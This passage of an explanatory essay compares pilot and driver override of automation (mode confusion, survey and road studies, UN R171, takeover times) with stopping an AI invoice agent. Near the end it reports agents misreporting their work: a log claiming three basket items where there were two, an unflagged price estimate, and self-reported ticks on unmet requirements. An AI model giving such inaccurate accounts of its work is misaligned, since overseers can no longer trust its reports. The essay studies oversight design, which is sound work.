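- *Off*: it controls neither.

Suppose the pilot's mental model has only Full and Off. In it, pressing the disconnect button turns everything off, and pushing on the wheel changes nothing. The computer starts with both models in Full and tries every possible event.

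| Event | Actual state | Pilot's belief | Do they match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Full | Full | Yes |
| From the start, the pilot presses disconnect | Off | Off | Yes |
| From the start, someone pushes hard on the wheel | Partial | Full | No |
| After the hard push, the pilot presses disconnect | Off | Off | Yes |

The search finds the mismatch after a single event. Removing the Partial state wouldn't be enough to prevent it. If a hard push turned the whole autopilot off without a signal, the pilot would still believe it was in Full, and nothing would be holding the altitude either. A signal would fix the problem if the pilot noticed and understood it, because the pilot's belief could then change with the autopilot's mode.

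The last row of the table helps explain why the A310's manual told pilots to disconnect the autopilot immediately if they suspected the plane was not behaving normally. The disconnect button turns the autopilot off from every state, so a pilot can use it without knowing which state the autopilot is in. An agent's stop button doesn't work like this if it leaves background jobs running.

Real systems are much larger. Rosenkrans describes how a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins modelled the flight guidance system of a regional jet. They used *model checking*, in which a program tests a rule in every state the model can reach, and *theorem proving*, which uses logic to prove that a rule always holds. Although they analysed only part of a simplified model, they found hidden modes, commands that the system ignored, and actions with unintended side effects.

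The same search should be practical for many software agents. If each of the invoice agent's eight functions can be on or off, there are at most 256 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. It is harder to know what users believe. Sarter and Woods found that pilots disagreed about how the automation worked, even though they had manuals and compulsory training. Users of an agent may have had no training, so an analyst would probably need several models of the user. The search can also show only that a mismatch is possible, so experiments would be needed to find out whether it happens often enough to matter.

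### Should an autopilot wait for the pilot before disconnecting?

When one pilot hands control to another, the second confirms having taken it. Eric Geiselman and three colleagues think autopilots should follow the same protocol. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society summarised their proposal in *Redesign for sudden autopilot disconnection needed, say flight safety experts* (2013). Geiselman compares a sudden disconnection to a pilot throwing up both hands and blurting out to the copilot, "Your plane!" US rules already required a light and a sound after an autopilot shut off. Geiselman and colleagues want the autopilot to give the warning first and hand over control only once the pilot has acknowledged it.

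They based the proposal on a study of two 2009 crashes, a Colgan Air flight in Buffalo and an Air France flight off Brazil. But the Air France crash also shows the danger of waiting. Ice had blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected because it lacked reliable readings. If it had waited for the pilots to answer, it would have had to keep flying on bad data. A busy or incapacitated pilot might not answer at all, so the system would still need a rule for when to stop waiting.

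Sarter and Woods had already objected to a broader idea, "management by consent", which requires every person and machine on the team to agree to an input before it takes effect. They argued that automation is supposed to reduce the pilot's work, and that having to approve everything would add to it. A single acknowledgement at handover is a much smaller burden, but it comes when the pilot may already have too much to do.

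US guidance recommends alerting pilots while the autopilot is still compensating for a problem, for example when it has to make a constant correction because ice is building up on the plane. Specialists call this "bark before bite". Rosenkrans explains that the alert gives the pilot time to disconnect the autopilot by hand before it disconnects itself. Early alerts work for problems that develop slowly, but not for a sensor that fails suddenly.

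The proposal concerns an autopilot about to give up control. When a person takes control, there is little reason to wait for another confirmation. A longer delay at Nagoya would only have prolonged the conflict between the pilots and the autopilot over the tail. In an override, authority should pass to the person immediately, with a clear signal of how much of it has passed.

A software agent can wait for acknowledgement more safely than an autopilot can, because much of its work can stop. If the invoice agent loses access to the accounts, it can leave invoice 81 unsent until the user replies.

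## What do drivers think is still automated after they override the car?

Drivers have fewer modes to keep track of than airline pilots, but they also get much less training, and what a car does after an override can depend on its settings. The Tesla Model 3 has a feature called Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Whenever Autosteer is on, so is *adaptive cruise control*, which holds a chosen speed and slows down to keep a distance from any vehicle in front. According to Tesla's *Autosteer*, a page of the owner's manual, turning the steering wheel even slightly cancels Autosteer. What happens to cruise control depends on a setting that some of the cars have:

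- Under *Double Click*, cruise control stays on.
- Under *Single Click*, cruise control goes off too.

The names refer to how many times the driver presses a button to switch Autosteer on. A driver who picks Single Click to save a press probably doesn't realise that the setting also determines what the car will do when they swerve.

Each setting has its own hazard. Suppose a driver has set cruise control to 70 miles per hour but is stuck behind a lorry doing 50. A car in the next lane drifts towards them, and they swerve into an empty lane on the other side. Under Double Click, cruise control stays on, so the car speeds up towards 70 now that the lorry is no longer ahead. This will surprise a driver who thinks they have taken over the whole car.

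Under Single Click, the car slows as if the driver had lifted a foot off the accelerator. In an electric car this can be abrupt, and anyone following in the new lane may have to brake. If the driver thinks cruise control is still on, nothing is keeping a distance from the traffic ahead, because that function is suspended and the driver hasn't taken it over. Only emergency braking might then prevent a collision.

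*2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2025), a page on a vehicle-records website, describes the Single Click hazard in what the site presents as an owner's report to the US road safety regulator. The owner had driven an older Model Y for four years, and its cruise control stayed on after a steering override. In the new car, swerving away from another vehicle turned off both cruise control and automated steering, and the owner had to accelerate hard to avoid being hit from behind. The site warns that nobody has independently verified such complaints, so this one only illustrates the hazard.

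Pressing the accelerator, by contrast, overrides the speed but doesn't cancel anything, and the car goes back to its set speed when the driver lifts off. Tesla warns that the car won't brake for obstacles while the driver's foot is on the pedal.

### What 838 people expected

Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked people what they thought would happen after overrides like these. Their online survey covered two kinds of automation, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, numbers as Levels 2 and 3 on its own scale:

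- In *partial automation* (Level 2), the car controls speed, distance and steering, but the driver has to supervise it constantly.
- In *conditional automation* (Level 3), the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver only has to be ready to take over when it asks.

Respondents considered seven scenarios. In three, the driver of a partially automated car pressed the brake, turned the steering wheel or pressed the accelerator. In another three, the driver of a conditionally automated car took the same actions, and in the last, that car asked the driver to take over. For each scenario, respondents chose who would mainly control the speed, the distance and the steering afterwards. The table shows the percentage who chose the driver, leaving out the few who answered "I don't know".

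| What happened | Automation | Speed | Distance | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver pressed the brake | Partial | 87.4 | 84.8 | 76.9 |
| Driver pressed the brake | Conditional | 82.8 | 74.1 | 51.9 |
| Driver turned the wheel | Partial | 46.1 | 47.1 | 93.9 |
| Driver turned the wheel | Conditional | 43.4 | 43.4 | 85.4 |
| Driver pressed the accelerator | Partial | 86.4 | 73.0 | 44.4 |
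| Driver pressed the accelerator | Conditional | 82.3 | 67.3 | 40.8 |
| Car asked the driver to take over | Conditional | Over 90 | Over 90 | Over 90 |

In every scenario where the driver acted first, more than 80 per cent of people expected to control the steering after turning the wheel and the speed after pressing a pedal. They split almost evenly over who controlled the speed after a turn of the wheel, and over who was steering after a press of the accelerator. But in partial automation, most thought that braking also gave them control of the steering, perhaps because pressing the brake switches off cruise control in most cars and so feels like a general off switch.

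Respondents also expected more capable automation to keep doing more of the driving after an override. The largest difference was in who would steer after the driver braked. About 77 per cent thought the driver would be steering in a partially automated car, compared with 52 per cent in a conditionally automated one.

Kim and colleagues then compared the answers for partial automation with owner's manuals published between 2021 and 2023 for nine cars from different brands.

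- **After braking**, all nine cars turned off speed and distance control, as most respondents expected. Five also turned off steering assistance, which would catch out the 23 per cent who thought the car would still be steering.
- **After a turn of the wheel**, all nine kept controlling speed and distance, although nearly half of respondents thought the driver would be doing so. Only five turned off steering assistance.
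- **After a press of the accelerator**, about half kept speed and distance control on. The others turned it off if the driver held the pedal down for long enough.

The 46 per cent who expected to control the speed after steering were therefore wrong about every car on the list, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3, but they would be right about a Tesla set to Single Click. The same belief can be correct in one car and dangerous in another, and some of the disagreement may come from drivers having used several cars.

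### How far to trust the survey

The wording of the questions probably affected the answers. Before the scenarios, respondents read that certain actions might disengage the automation, meaning turn it off. This may have led some to answer "the driver" for functions that would really have stayed on. The steering scenario described a driver who turned the wheel "to override the car steering", which almost tells respondents who would be steering afterwards. The high figures for the function that the driver touched are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. The even splits over the other functions are more informative, because the scenarios contained no such hint about them.

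Respondents also had to choose who was *mainly* performing each task. Many lane-keeping systems only nudge the steering, so a person could correctly answer "the driver" while the system was still on. Kim and colleagues suggest this is one reason so many people said the driver was steering, even though four of the nine cars left steering assistance on.

An even split could mean that two groups hold firm, opposite beliefs, or that many people are guessing. Kim and colleagues favour the first explanation because fewer than 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know". But people often guess in online surveys when a wrong answer has no consequences. The difference matters to designers because a driver who knows they are unsure might check the display, while one with a firm belief probably won't.

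Some people also apparently expected to steer without holding the wheel. In the conditionally automated car, 15 per cent thought the car would be steering after the driver had turned the wheel, but 23 per cent said they wouldn't keep their hands on the wheel. Only 229 of the 838 respondents had used both adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, so most were imagining a situation they had never been in.

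Respondents agreed most when the car asked them to take over, but they differed on how they would do it. They could choose more than one action, and 73 per cent said they would put their hands on the wheel, 55 per cent would brake, 46 per cent would turn the wheel and 34 per cent would press a button. In a real car, these actions could leave different automated functions running.

### Sixteen drivers on a real road

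Watching people drive avoids some of these problems. For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025) had 16 drivers take a modified Volvo along a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, for about 45 minutes in September 2022. All regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, but a person hidden in the back seat simulated Level 3 by driving the car. The drivers thought aloud during the drive, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

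Three drivers accidentally turned off Level 2 a total of six times by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They noticed some time later but didn't know why it had happened. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Because these drivers didn't know they had overridden the automation, they had no reason to wonder which functions were now theirs.

Three drivers were also unsure which mode the car was in after they took over from Level 3, even though every driver understood the takeover requests. The car issued four of these on each half of the route. After a takeover, the car was in manual driving, but two of the three had expected it to return to Level 2, which they had been using before Level 3 came on. One explained, "If I was in cruise control, I still wanted to be in that one."

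This expectation is reasonable because the drivers had switched on Level 2 first and then Level 3 on top of it. If ending Level 3 undoes only the latest step, Level 2 should still be on. Many everyday devices work this way. Music, for example, often resumes after a phone call. The car's designers had instead treated a takeover as the end of all automation, so a driver who thought Level 2 was still on could let go of the wheel and leave the car with no steering control.

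Over 90 per cent of survey respondents had expected to do everything after a takeover request, which seems to contradict these two drivers. But the survey didn't include an earlier mode that the car could return to. The drivers in Gothenburg had recently used one, since each stretch of Level 3 lasted a few minutes at most. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson point out that after a longer stretch, drivers might not remember which mode they had been using before.

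All three cases occurred at the driver's first takeover, so the confusion may clear up quickly with practice. However, the researchers could count only the confusion that drivers expressed or showed, and their presence in the car may have made drivers more careful than usual. For safety, they had told drivers to end Level 3 only by pressing two buttons, so the experiment can't show what drivers would believe after grabbing the wheel from a car that was driving itself.

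The drives give another reason to be cautious about the survey, because people evidently don't always do what they know they should. More than 99 per cent of the survey's respondents said they would keep their hands on the wheel after overriding partial automation. On the road, 5 of the 16 drivers took their hands off while Level 2 was on, although the researchers had told them not to. The situations differ, because these drivers hadn't just overridden anything, and some seemed to be testing the car.

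### Would a sound or a better display help?

Telling drivers when a function switches off may not be enough, because they can miss the signal. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers in a partially automated car in ordinary traffic on a public highway. Some turned off the automation by accident and carried on as if the car were still driving. The car had signalled the change with a sound and on the display, but Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson report that drivers still missed it.

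The car's speed often alerted them. Drivers who thought cruise control was on realised their mistake when the car didn't slow down as they expected. This is risky, because by the time the driver learns that nobody is controlling the distance, it is already shrinking. But the driver does find out within seconds, while the user with the invoices has no such cue and might hear about the retry job from an annoyed customer days later.

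Most of these accidental deactivations happened early in the drives, so practice may reduce them. They also don't show that sounds are useless. A sound can alert drivers to a change without making clear what changed or what they now have to do.

A later survey, *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), tested displays more systematically with 1,080 people who had used Level 2 cars. It combined three pictures of cruise control, five pictures of lane keeping and three ways of dealing with the driver's hands to make 45 versions of a dashboard display. Each person saw one version, with both functions on, and judged who was controlling the car.

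The pictures of cruise control and lane keeping made no significant difference. Whichever ones they saw, people disagreed widely about who was controlling the speed and the steering. The information about hands did make a difference:

| What the display had | Correctly answered that hands must stay on the wheel |
| --- | --- |
| An icon of hands on a wheel, with the text "Keep hands on steering wheel" | 94.4% |
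| The icon alone | 87.8% |
| Neither | 82.5% |

All the respondents had read beforehand that they must keep their hands on the wheel, which helps explain why even the group shown neither an instruction nor pictures did well. The displays were still images, so nobody had to notice a change while driving. Even so, a plain instruction about the driver's own job worked better than pictures of what the car was doing. For an AI agent, this suggests that a message such as "Check for duplicates before you send" would probably work better than an icon showing that the duplicate check is off.

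Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson doubt that displays alone can solve the problem. If drivers expect the car to return to Level 2 and it switches to manual instead, a clearer signal may correct them each time, but the car's design will keep causing the mistake. They recommend rules for changing modes that are consistent and close to what drivers already expect. Matching expectations is hard, because the earlier survey found no common expectation about what happens to speed control after the driver steers. Any rule for that case will surprise many drivers at first, so it matters more that every car uses the same one.

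### What the UN rules require

International regulation has settled some of these questions. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), governs the approval of cars that assist with both speed and steering while the driver stays responsible (Level 2). It requires that drivers be able to override the system or deactivate it safely at any time.

The regulation distinguishes overriding the system from deactivating it. An override is a temporary intervention through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering, and the system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority. Deactivation switches the system off, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on again. The 2024 text has separate rules for each control.

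| What the driver does | What this overrides | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brakes harder than the system | Speed and distance control | It stays off until the driver takes a separate action |
| Accelerates harder than the system | Speed and distance control | It resumes by itself |
| Steers | Steering assistance | The rule doesn't specify |

Drivers must never need more than 50 newtons of steering force to override the system, about the weight of five kilograms. This is less than half the force that disconnected part of the autopilot on Aeroflot 593. The system may still let drivers make small corrections, such as to avoid a pothole.

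Under these rules, each control needs to override only its own function, but most survey respondents expected the brake to return steering to them as well. Respondents split on what speed control should do when the driver steers, and the rules don't settle this. A manufacturer can apparently leave it on or turn it off, and Tesla has a setting for each.

UNECE is stricter about deactivation. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that continuously controls speed or steering, such as ordinary cruise control. This rules out the kind of fallback that two of the Gothenburg drivers expected, although they expected it from Level 3, which the regulation doesn't cover. A driver who switches the system off therefore doesn't need to remember what was on before.

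Manufacturers must also ensure *mode awareness*, meaning that drivers know what the system is doing and what is left to them. The car must indicate whether the system or feature is active or on standby, and its signals must be unambiguous. If a fault disables only some features, the display must show which ones remain or which are missing. Such a display would have helped the three airline pilots who told Sarter and Woods that they couldn't tell what was still working after a partial failure.

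However, manufacturers demonstrate mode awareness by complying with the rules on signals, warnings and monitoring of the driver's attention. The regulation doesn't require manufacturers to measure what drivers believe after an override. Given how little the displays in the 2025 survey changed people's beliefs, a car could meet the rules and still leave many drivers mistaken about what is still automated. UNECE acknowledges that it can't guarantee that drivers will read and understand the information manufacturers provide.

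The rules have since changed to allow more automation. The United Nations (2025) announced that a first set of amendments was binding from 26 September 2025. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), they cover cars that start manoeuvres themselves and cars that skip some reminders to hold the wheel. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) keeps the definition of an override and the driver's right to override at any time. It also slightly strengthens the duty on mode awareness by requiring the system's design to ensure it, where the original text called for "strategies" from manufacturers.

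The parties to the UN agreement behind these regulations adopted another set of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). That January, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, had warned in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the new rules would allow risky technology. During the drafting, Norway's representative had also worried that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The 2024 survey supports this concern, because respondents expected more capable automation to keep more functions after an override. If a Level 2 car feels like a Level 3 car, drivers may rely on it for functions that an override has already returned to them.

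### From the steering wheel to the stop button

Every override in these studies used a control that drivers associate with a particular function. Turning the steering wheel affects the steering, but drivers may hold different beliefs about whether the car still controls the speed. Similarly, a user who types into invoice 81 while the agent is filling it in would probably expect to be in charge of that invoice, but users might well disagree about whether the agent was still checking it for duplicates.

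A stop button isn't tied to any one function, and it doesn't show which of the agent's eight functions it controls. Some users will treat it like the brake pedal and assume it turns off everything, including the retry job. Others may think they have stopped only the sending, because that was what they could see happening.

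## How long does a person need after taking control?

A user can press stop in under a second, but may need several minutes to work out what the agent has done. Researchers studying cars have mostly timed the quick part. A takeover involves at least four steps, and each takes time.

| What the person does | In a car | With the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notices a problem | Hears an alarm or sees a stopped lorry | Sees a wrong tax rate |
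| Takes a first action | Brakes or turns the wheel | Presses stop |
| Understands the situation | Works out what the traffic is doing and what the car still controls | Finds the cause of the error and the customers it affected |
| Performs steadily | Steers and holds a speed as well as in ordinary driving | Sends corrected invoices without adding new mistakes |

People don't always follow this order. A driver may brake hard before knowing what is in the road, and someone fixing a spreadsheet may study it for a long time before changing anything.

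### What takeover time leaves out

*Takeover time* runs from the event that prompts a takeover to the person's first control action. In most experiments, the event is a *takeover request*, such as a sound and a message telling the driver to take control. Researchers commonly end the measurement when the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, treats these movements as the driver's first conscious input. Other studies end the measurement when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button, so the same takeover could be recorded as taking two different times.

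Takeover time therefore covers only the first two rows of the table, partly because a simulator can record a pedal movement to a fraction of a second but cannot record understanding that way. By this measure, a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second scores better than one who checks the mirror and changes lane safely after three.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of these measurements. It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers in each condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The newer review by Liang and colleagues quotes the same figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But it also cites 1,143 takeovers in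 real cars from four manufacturers, for which Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds.

Much of the range comes from differences in what the experiments asked people to do. The average of nearly 20 seconds is from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In another, participants had to brake as soon as they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. An average across such different tasks is little help in estimating how long any particular driver needs.

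### What makes drivers faster or slower

Comparisons within a single experiment are more useful because they change one condition and keep the rest the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences across experiments.

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device, compared with not using one | 1.33 seconds slower |
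| Doing a visual task hands-free, compared with no task | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A takeover request, compared with none | 0.58 seconds faster |
| A request with sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer experiments, but a broader statistical model also linked both kinds of warning to faster takeovers. In that model, drivers took about 2.15 seconds to take over in a typical urgent situation, and 3.43 seconds when urgency was low and everything else was the same.

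Drivers evidently take longer when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish how quickly drivers *can* take over from how quickly they *want* to. Someone with 15 seconds to spare may check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. A slow takeover can therefore mean the driver is confused or just careful, so Zhang and colleagues advise designers not to treat a low average takeover time as a goal in itself.

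Drivers holding a device are slower to take over because they have to move their arms back to the controls. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, this movement took longer than perceiving and processing the warning. The delay hardly matters for someone whose hands are already on a keyboard. The result for sound probably carries over better, since a user working in another window can miss a silent message from an agent. But an alarm only helps the user notice the problem sooner, and they still have to work out which customers have the wrong invoice.

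The averages probably make drivers look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove in more than one condition, which gave them practice. Experiments also left out drivers who never responded, because those drivers had no takeover time to record. Users of a reliable agent might go months without overriding it, so they are more like drivers taking over for the first time than for the second.

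### Drivers who are not in a hurry

Most experiments gave drivers only a few seconds to take control, although unhurried takeovers, such as before a planned motorway exit, should be much more common. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton therefore measured unhurried takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task, according to *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, a report in the engineering magazine Eureka. Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, during which a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres.

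Designers who plan for the average driver would leave the slowest drivers far too little time. The University of Southampton made the same point when it announced the results in *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and it urged designers to consider the full range of takeover times.

The distracting task lengthened takeover times but didn't significantly increase the number of steering corrections afterwards, so the slow drivers weren't necessarily bad at taking over. They may have used the extra seconds to prepare. The experiment had no comparison with ordinary manual driving, so it can't show whether anyone drove normally straight after taking control.

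### How long steering takes to settle

In a 2014 simulator experiment, Natasha Merat and colleagues studied what drivers do after their first action. They compared drivers' behaviour over successive five-second periods after the automation handed over control. Drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering, more than ten times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis.

Acting fast can make the next half-minute harder. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or steering too sharply. In their own analysis, they measured only how quickly drivers responded, and they warn against using it to decide how much time is safe.

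Liang and colleagues try to work out a safe warning time by adding extra time, called a *takeover buffer*, to the expected takeover time. They took ten studies that had recommended how much warning drivers should get and subtracted the takeover times from those recommendations. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover time 2.65 seconds. On these figures, a car should give its driver nearly nine seconds of warning, and the driver would first act less than a third of the way through that time.

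The six seconds are a rough guide at best. Five of the ten studies tested only two warning times and recommended the longer one, so the result depends heavily on which times the researchers tested. The studies also used different criteria for a good takeover, such as safety or comfort. Liang and colleagues add that a very early request can backfire because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

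### When the driver decides to take over

In every experiment in the meta-analysis, drivers took over in response to a request or a dangerous event. Someone who presses stop on an agent is often more like a driver who takes control to overtake another car. Nobody has asked them to intervene, and they usually know why they are doing it.

Madigan, Louw and Merat (2018), in *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing*, studied takeovers of this kind. Twenty-nine people drove a simulator along a motorway at about 70 miles per hour. Twelve times in each drive, a vehicle doing 50 moved into their lane about 180 metres ahead, and they had to overtake it. They did this in three separate drives:

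- In the manual drive, they controlled the car throughout.
- In the partially automated drive, they had to take control from the car to overtake, then switch the automation back on.
- In the conditionally automated drive, they only had to use the indicator, and the car overtook by itself.

Drivers signalled after 6.00 seconds on average in the manual drive, 5.90 in the conditionally automated drive and 7.08 in the partially automated drive. These times can't be compared directly with the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis, because these drivers had no need to hurry. The difference of about one second between the partially automated and manual drives is more useful. Madigan and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra second to check the traffic or the automation, or just to get their hands and feet into position.

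That extra second wasn't enough for them to drive as steadily as they did manually. They changed lanes more sharply, with a peak sideways acceleration of 0.88 metres per second squared compared with 0.73, and their speed varied more. Their lane changes got smoother after about six attempts but never quite matched manual driving. The variation in speed did not improve over the twelve attempts.

Some of the sharpness may have come from the controls, since drivers could switch off the automation by turning the wheel more than 2 degrees, which could have encouraged them to start with a jerk. The overtaking lane was also always empty, so drivers never had to judge a gap while taking over. In real traffic, they might have waited longer or made worse mistakes. The differences were modest, but they show that people don't drive normally right away, even when they choose when to take over.

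### Switching off cruise control in Munich

A road experiment in Munich measured how long a driver's speed took to settle after an override. Varotto, Farah and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptations in driver behaviour characteristics during control transitions*, had 23 BMW employees drive about 35 kilometres of motorway during the rush hour. The car had adaptive cruise control, but the drivers always steered. They were free to override the cruise control whenever they liked, and did so 326 times:

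- In 119 cases they switched it off, usually with the brake.
- In 207 cases they overruled it by pressing the accelerator, which left it on.

Varotto and colleagues counted the speed as settled once it no longer changed significantly from one second to the next.

| Traffic | Time to settle after switching off | Average drop in speed | Time to settle after overruling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 8 seconds | 20 km/h | 5 seconds |
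| Medium | 9 seconds | 19 km/h | 3 seconds |
| Heavy | 4 seconds | 11 km/h | 5 seconds |

These times are much shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds in Merat's experiment, possibly because the Munich drivers had been steering all along and only had to take back control of the speed. If so, that would support leaving people in charge of part of a task. But the two experiments measured different things, and one took place on a real road and the other in a simulator, so comparing them isn't a fair test of this idea.

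The figures also include slowing down that the drivers intended. Someone who brakes for a slower car ahead will keep losing speed for a few seconds, however skilled they are. To separate this from an effect of taking over, the researchers compared how two of the drivers braked just after switching off cruise control with how they braked when driving manually in similar traffic. Both braked harder just after switching it off. One slowed by an average of 1.15 metres per second squared, compared with 0.18 in ordinary driving. This suggests that taking over has a real effect, but two drivers are too few to show how common it is.

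Ten seconds after drivers had switched off cruise control, it was on again about 29 per cent of the time. Drivers can hand back speed control this quickly because the car needs little information about what they did in the meantime, whereas a software agent may need a record of exactly what the user changed.

### Do real takeovers look like the simulator?

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 people in their everyday driving of partially automated cars. They excluded takeovers for planned manoeuvres such as turns, lane changes and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers during otherwise continuous driving.

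These recordings can't be used to test the average of 2.72 seconds, because most of the takeovers had no request to measure from. The sequence of request, action and manual control also doesn't describe everyday driving well. In 65.6 per cent of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how the cars work, since braking often turns the automation off.

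More importantly, the recordings and the simulators both show that the danger can outlast the first action. Wang and Zhou measured *time to collision*, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of six seconds. If nothing changes for a second, the gap shrinks to 25 metres and the time to collision to five seconds.

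Time to collision starts to rise only when the driver slows, relative to the car ahead, at a rate greater than the closing speed squared divided by the gap, so touching the brake doesn't immediately reverse the fall. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, that rate is about 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If the driver waits until the gap is 10 metres, it is 2.5 metres per second squared.

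In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the lowest time to collision came in the five seconds after the switch-off rather than the five before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds, meaning that the gap had stopped closing or the time to collision was back to its earlier level.

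In most of these cases, the most dangerous moment came after the driver first touched the brake, so a researcher who stopped measuring at that point would have missed it. This doesn't show that taking over made the drivers less safe. They often took over because the gap was already closing, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if they hadn't.

### Understanding comes first in office work

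Because most office work can wait, people can find out what has happened before they act. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber studied about 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers for *Resumption strategies for interrupted programming tasks* (2011). The programmers started editing again within a minute of returning in only about one session in ten. Most looked at other parts of the code before changing anything.

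Those programmers were returning to their own work. Someone who takes over from an agent has to reconstruct work they may never have seen, which should take longer.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this. They used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. The interface lists the agent's steps beside screenshots of the pages it visited, and users can take over the browser at any time.

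In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent several tasks. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and used an estimate instead. Three of those six participants noticed the problem and could have taken over, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

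The agent's log could also mislead people. One participant ordering a pizza read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. A user who relies on the invoice agent's log to find out who received a wrong invoice runs the same risk, so also checking the email account's sent folder would be safer.

### A faster check that was not much more accurate

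In the last study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve other employees each judged eight finished answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
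| Correct judgments of all answers | 73% | 77% |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but their judgments were hardly more accurate. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this. The ticks were based on the agent's own account of its work, so one could appear beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet.

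With only 12 people, the results are uncertain, and the data are compatible with no difference in speed. Participants also had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, shown by a timer that turned red, so some may have stopped checking sooner than they otherwise would have. The researchers wrote the new display's notes by hand, and software might write worse ones.

The times measure something different from takeover time in a car, because participants only had to decide whether finished work was right. They didn't have to stop an agent, find out what was still running or repair any damage.

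The timing method from car research would not help much here. If researchers stopped timing at the user's first action, they would stop when the user pressed the override button, before most of the user's work had begun. It would be better to ask users at intervals what the agent had done and what it was still doing, and record when they could answer correctly. Researchers could then separately time how long users took to finish the task without new errors.

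### How many more invoices go out?

Suppose the agent sends one invoice every 3 seconds, and the user needs 20 seconds to understand what is wrong with the tax rate. If the agent has just sent an invoice and carries on, it will send six more wrong invoices in that time. If pressing stop suspends the sending, no more go out, provided no email is already on its way and the retry job stops too.

Twenty seconds is optimistic. The study of Magentic-UI involved different tasks, but its times give an idea of what a slower user would face.

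| Time to understand the problem | More invoices if sending continues | More invoices if sending is suspended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 6 | 0 |
| 230 seconds (new display) | 76 | 0 |
| 271 seconds (ordinary display) | 90 | 0 |

If sending continues, 14 fewer customers get a wrong invoice with the better display. Suspending the sending prevents any more wrong invoices with either display, but the remaining customers get their invoices a few minutes late.

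Suspending the agent doesn't undo what it did before the user noticed the problem. At this pace, the agent sent its first 80 invoices in four minutes, and if all of them had the wrong rate, most of the damage was done before anyone pressed stop. Better warnings could help users notice sooner.

Zhang and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect hazards from further away, instead of trying to speed up their reactions. In a car, that requires new equipment and might gain a few seconds. The designer of an invoice agent can give users as long as they need by having the agent pause all sending as soon as the user presses stop.

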